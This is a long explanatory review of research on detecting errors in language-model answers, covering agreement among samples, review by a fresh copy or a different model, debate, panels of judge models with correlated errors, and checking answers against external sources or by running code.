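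For that test, the researchers took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model, all with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen3. The best measure they tried was *final-layer entropy*, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen3.

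Final-layer entropy can reflect doubt that the top token's probability does not. If the top token has a probability of 0.96, the entropy is 0.17 when one other token has the remaining 0.04, but 0.32 when forty tokens share that remainder equally.

The practical advantage over average token probability was small, as that score reached 0.661 and 0.723 on the same answers. Using either score to withhold the least certain fifth of all confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3.

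*The Alignment Paradox* reports a large increase in confident errors after Mistral was post-trained, but the exact counts are uncertain because two of its tables conflict. One lists 97 confident errors for the base model and 1,366 for the post-trained version, while the other lists 63 and 1,630. The tables also differ on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

### Where a wrong consensus comes from

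A wrong answer can easily win a vote if the model gives it more often than any other answer to that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They define a run as a set of 32 or 50 samples for one question. For each run with a wrong majority, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated runs by drawing answers independently at those frequencies, and kept the ones in which a wrong answer won.

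The result is a ratio,

φ = average agreement in the simulated wrong runs / average agreement in the real ones.

A φ of 1 means that a fixed preference for certain wrong answers accounts for all the agreement. In Ding's data, φ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. A simulation that instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the possible wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement. Majority voting works best when mistakes are scattered, but these were concentrated on certain wrong answers.

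Zhang, Tang and colleagues also drew their own samples from five open-weight models of the Qwen and Gemma families, always with the same prompt. In all ten combinations of model and test, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06. They contrast this with GPT-4.1, but note that the sampling procedures differed as well as the models.

The sampling procedure is the more likely explanation. Samples drawn with the same weights, prompt and temperature are independent apart from small rounding effects, so φ should be close to 1. But the GPT-4.1 runs came from different people using different prompts. Suppose one prompt makes a model give wrong answer A 90% of the time and wrong answer B 10% of the time, and another prompt does the reverse. Agreement within each run is about 0.9. If the estimates pool both prompts equally, the simulated votes will split evenly and agreement will be only about 0.56, so φ will be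 about 0.62.

The researchers' check supports this. When they let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to match the AIME data.

Drawing more samples with one prompt only measures the model's preference more precisely, but changing the prompt can reveal that the preference was fragile. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4.1 mini runs on the same question and found that the majority answer changed in 40% of GPQA pairs and 82% of AIME pairs. Among GPQA pairs where at least 98% of the samples had agreed, it still changed in 17%.

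### How much agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often the model is right about similar questions and on how often its wrong answers agree. If a is the model's accuracy on those questions, the odds that an answer is right, given that the samples agree, are

a/(1 − a) × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong).

In the study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones were highly consistent. Low consistency was therefore a much stronger signal than high consistency. It divided the odds that an answer was right by about 5, while high consistency multiplied them by about 1.5.

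The table compares their results with Ding's. "High agreement" means a consistency score of at least 0.8 for the finance questions and at least 80% of samples agreeing for GPQA. The last column for GPQA is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Models and questions | Accuracy overall | With high agreement | With lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 94% | 66% |
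| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 58% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 52% | about 35% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 40% | 50% | about 30% |

In every row, answers with lower agreement were wrong more often, so disagreement is a useful warning even for a weak model. Answers with high agreement were right 94% of the time on the finance questions but only about half the time for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. A cut-off of 80% agreement therefore doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, and a company that chose it using easy questions would accept many more errors on hard ones.

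Agreement among samples can also save computing time, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. In a simulation on his GPQA and AIME samples, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. This took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.

A user who sees twenty matching answers still needs to know roughly how often the model is right on that kind of question. If high consistency always multiplied the odds of being right by 1.5, it would raise the chance of a correct answer from 91% to about 94% on the finance questions. On obscure questions that the model gets right only 20% of the time, it would raise the chance to about 27%, so a consistent answer would still probably be wrong.

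## Review by a fresh copy or a different model

*Independent review* means checking an answer with a reader that did not produce it and does not see the conversation that led to it. The reader is usually another language model, because human review is slower and more expensive. A model that gives the same wrong birth year in all twenty samples will look certain, but a reviewer that does not make the same mistake could still catch the error.

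How much a review can add depends on what the reviewer shares with the author. A model that checks its own answer in the same conversation shares everything, including the reasoning behind any mistake. A fresh copy of the model shares the weights but not the conversation. A model from another company shares neither, though it probably learned from much of the same text.

### Asking the model to look again

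The simplest way to review a model's answer is to reply "check your answer". In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. The models they tested are now several generations old.

A newer result suggests one reason for the failure. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that Tsui (2026) tested 14 open models without reasoning training. The models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it appeared as someone else's text, so they evidently had the knowledge to fix it.

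If the context is the obstacle, the same model should review better in a new conversation. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts, 30 in total. Song planted five errors in each, and Opus then reviewed the work under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | Problems reported per piece | Reports that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
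|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| The original conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| The finished piece and the original request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8 |
| The original conversation and a first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7 |

F1 combines the two percentages into a score that is high only when both are high. The fresh copy did clearly better than a second review in the same conversation. Its lead over a single review in that conversation was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

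An earlier version of the paper reported a large lead for the fresh copy (37.2 against 25.7), based on the first of three runs. The lead shrank when Song averaged over the runs and excluded one run of same-conversation review. Song excluded it because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. The fresh copy's lead would have been statistically significant with that run included, so the result depends on the decision to exclude it.

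Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. However, a program matched reports to errors by line number and shared keywords, so a correct report in different words could count as a miss.

A bigger limitation is that Song planted the errors. They did not come from something false that Opus had learned, so a fresh copy had a fair chance of knowing the right answer. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a fresh copy would catch mistakes that it would make too.

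### A fresh copy is one more sample

When the mistake is the model's own, a fresh copy that answers the question from scratch is one more draw from the same answer distribution. In the birth-year example, it would disagree with a printed "1962" 70% of the time and with a printed "1961" 45% of the time. If the model gives 1962 in every sample, the fresh copy will agree every time.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make these extra draws more specific. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, and in one version answers those questions without seeing the draft. It then revises the draft to match its answers. If the draft lists a politician among people born in Boston, the model has to answer "Where was she born?" without an earlier claim to copy. This can catch a name wrongly included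 in a long list, but not a birthplace that the model also gets wrong when asked directly.

A fresh copy may also judge quality by the same standards as the copy that wrote the answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models rate their own output higher than comparable text from other sources. This preference can have little effect when a reviewer checks a birth year, but it can have more when the reviewer compares two research reports and has to decide what counts as good.

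### A different model reads the answer

A second model can check an answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the answer once, and measure how surprising the answer is to it. They call this *cross-model perplexity*:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the second model gives to each token, based on everything before it. If the answer is the single token "1962" and the second model gives it a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1/0.05 = 20. If the probability is 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. A high value flags a likely error. A related score, *cross-model entropy*, measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whichever token the first model chose.

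They tested pairs drawn from seven models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. The table compares cross-model perplexity with other methods for pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Method | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without | School maths |
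|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model if the answer is true | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model, 10 samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Check if the second model gives the same answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Having the second model answer the question itself beat both reading scores on all four tests, but it takes more computation. The 0.898 on maths is less impressive than it looks, because in some pairs the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first solved 24% or 37%, so a user with access to both should take the second model's answer.

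Two models of the same size can be a useful pair. When Qwen2.5 7B read OLMo 7B's answers on MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, no better than guessing. But on trivia, where Qwen and Mistral 7B were almost equally accurate, Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Perplexity is also higher for a correct answer that the second model would have worded differently.

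### Comparing answers from several models

Semantic entropy depends on how much one model's answers differ from each other. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also measure how far they are from other models' answers. They score the similarity of each pair of answers and calculate

sample disagreement = 1 − average similarity within the model,

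cross-model disagreement = average similarity within the model − average similarity to other models.

They treat the second quantity as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and add it to the first. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels, so the total is 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers. Suppose a model always answers 1962, other models always answer 1961, and different years have a similarity of zero. The model's sample disagreement is 0, but the total is 1.

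Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. The total had a higher average AUROC on every dataset, with the largest gain (0.15) on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, the total scored 0.70 for GPT-4o, against 0.59 for sample disagreement alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53.

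These gains improve accuracy less than one might expect from the AUROC. If a user discarded the fifth of HotpotQA answers with the most sample disagreement, 66.2% of the rest would be right. Using the total instead would raise that to 69.2%.

Like semantic entropy, the method counts different correct answers as uncertainty. Its gain was small on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but the gain would also be small if the models had all learned the same misconceptions.

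Tan and colleagues tried to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. They trained a probe on the hidden states of a second model as it read the first model's answer, then took a weighted average of its score and that of a probe on the first model. On repeated errors, adding the second model raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from a different one.

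The table shows what happened when different models read Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B itself scored 0.83.

| Second model | Probe on the second model | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.88 |

A model less than half the size of the one that wrote an answer could detect errors in it almost as well as a probe on the answering model's own hidden states. When Qwen2.5 72B was the reader, the best weighting gave the answering model's states no weight. Access to those states is therefore less useful than it might seem if a larger model can read the answer.

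### Debate

In a debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The final answer usually comes from a vote or an average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes most of the improvement to the vote, which would work without the debate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means an answer is off by a factor of 100. Across 15 open models, a single copy had an average error of 2.281. Averaging five copies of the same model reduced this to 2.251, and two rounds of reading and revising reduced it further to 2.233. Averaging alone accounted for more than half of this small improvement.

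In a second set of runs on the same questions, some copies revised their answers without seeing any other copy's answer. Their error fell by 0.029, compared with 0.021 for copies that saw their teammates' answers. The difference may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that seeing teammates' answers helped.

Debate reduced the typical spread of the copies' answers by 93% but hardly changed the part of the error that all copies of a model share. When copies revised their answers alone, the spread grew. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the answers are counted before the debate, since afterwards the copies may agree only because they have read each other's answers.

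These models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off. Because of a software fault, some copies also received garbled versions of their teammates' numbers. Leaving out the affected teams did not change the results for copies of one model, but Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debates between different models.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

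Review by a different model works only if that model makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample of a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of those questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time.

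The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right. Suppose Llama correctly answered 80% of the questions Qwen got wrong and repeated Qwen's error on half of the rest. The overlap would be 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure and 50% by Kim and colleagues'.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this similarity, and some of the errors that a single model repeats. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so one third is a low baseline. Neither point makes a second model's agreement more reassuring to a user when the answer really is wrong.

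Kim and colleagues also show that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions the grading model had missed.

A small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* suggests that newer models have the same problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14 (71%). The paper estimates that chance alone would produce a 38% match. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the match was 6 of 12 (50%), which could be chance.

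The evidence from forecasting seems even stronger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors (the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0) had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

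I think the figure of 0.77 overstates how similar the models are, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two programs pick forecasts at random, independently of each other, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the programs' errors is

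0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

These programs have nothing in common, yet their errors are more correlated than the three models' errors were. A better sign of shared bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the frequency of events by 7 to 14 percentage points, an error that averaging their forecasts would not remove.

In a benchmark of Colombian law, shared errors limited how much a majority vote among models could correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong about the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

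At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to show that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer, but that voting fails to find the right answers. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing independently would include a right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Voting still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average, so it would help a user who didn't know which model was best.

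### The effective number of reviewers

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. If n reviewers have equally variable errors and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more would never bring the total above 1/r, which in this case is 2.

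Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models labelled the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the formula for a panel of 21 judges that checked labels for online shopping. The table adds the figures from Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions.

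| Panel | Number | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model, estimation | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Answers from different models, estimation | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel got 72.0% of the labels right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on the first set.

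Some of the correlation on these sentence pairs may come from a shared reading of the instructions. The dataset includes many pairs on which people disagree, and the models labelled too many pairs as contradictions. If the models all apply a stricter standard than most people do, the formula counts this as a shared error. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, but the labels treated as correct were those chosen by a majority of these annotators.

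Whether a panel beats its best member depends on its members' accuracy as well as its effective number of independent votes. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* together beat the best single judge, although they were worth only 2.6 independent votes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of just one of them, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

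### Choosing between a different reviewer and a better one

Developers often choose a reviewer from another company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much this helps. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

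p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Cutting each reviewer's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%.

The experiments covered 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, and used probes on hidden states to read each model's verdict on a fixed set of claims. With one kind of probe, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). On average, disagreement between the models exposed about 40% of the better model's errors.

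Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. When two models gave yes/no answers on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims they both accepted were false. The check could prove an error rate of at least 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

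### What a reviewer's approval is worth

A reviewer that shares the author's mistakes can still help, but mainly when it objects. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and the reviewer approves 90% of the right ones.

| Wrong answers the reviewer approves | Chance of error if approved | Chance of error if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 80% | 18% | 33% |

In the second row, approval lowers the chance of error by only two percentage points, which hardly justifies skipping another check. A rejected answer is still much more likely than average to be wrong.

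Unanimous approval by a panel is stronger evidence than one reviewer's approval, but weaker than the number of reviewers suggests. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with about 63% on the other pairs. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous label would almost never have been wrong.

### Looking it up or running it

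Checking an answer against a birth register or a program's output can catch an error that every model makes, because neither source depends on what language models learned in training. The register would show whether the politician was born in 1961 or 1962, even if all 15 models in a panel gave 1962 as the answer.

Some of the hardest Colombian law questions show this. One referred to a government resolution that Manrique and colleagues had not included in the prompt, and none of the 15 models answered it correctly. Another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, issued after many of the models' training data ended, and only one model answered correctly. Without the resolution or the ruling, additional reviewers could do little more than guess.

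Looking things up also exposes invented sources. When the models answered legal questions in their own words, only about half of the laws they cited were correct, and the rest either did not apply or did not exist. Anyone can search for a law to see whether it exists, but judging whether it applies may take a lawyer. Answers still need checking when the model has a search tool. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial legal tools that retrieve documents answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.

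The equivalent check for code is to run it. The errors Song planted included crashes and loops that ran one step too many or too few, and a test with a known correct output would catch many of these regardless of what the reviewer believed. But the expected output has to come from a source other than the model that wrote the code. If the model misread the request and then wrote its own tests, the code could pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

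A calculation tool can make answers worse if the arithmetic was not the problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and used a program to multiply them. The average error rose by 0.54 powers of ten because the models had chosen the wrong factors.
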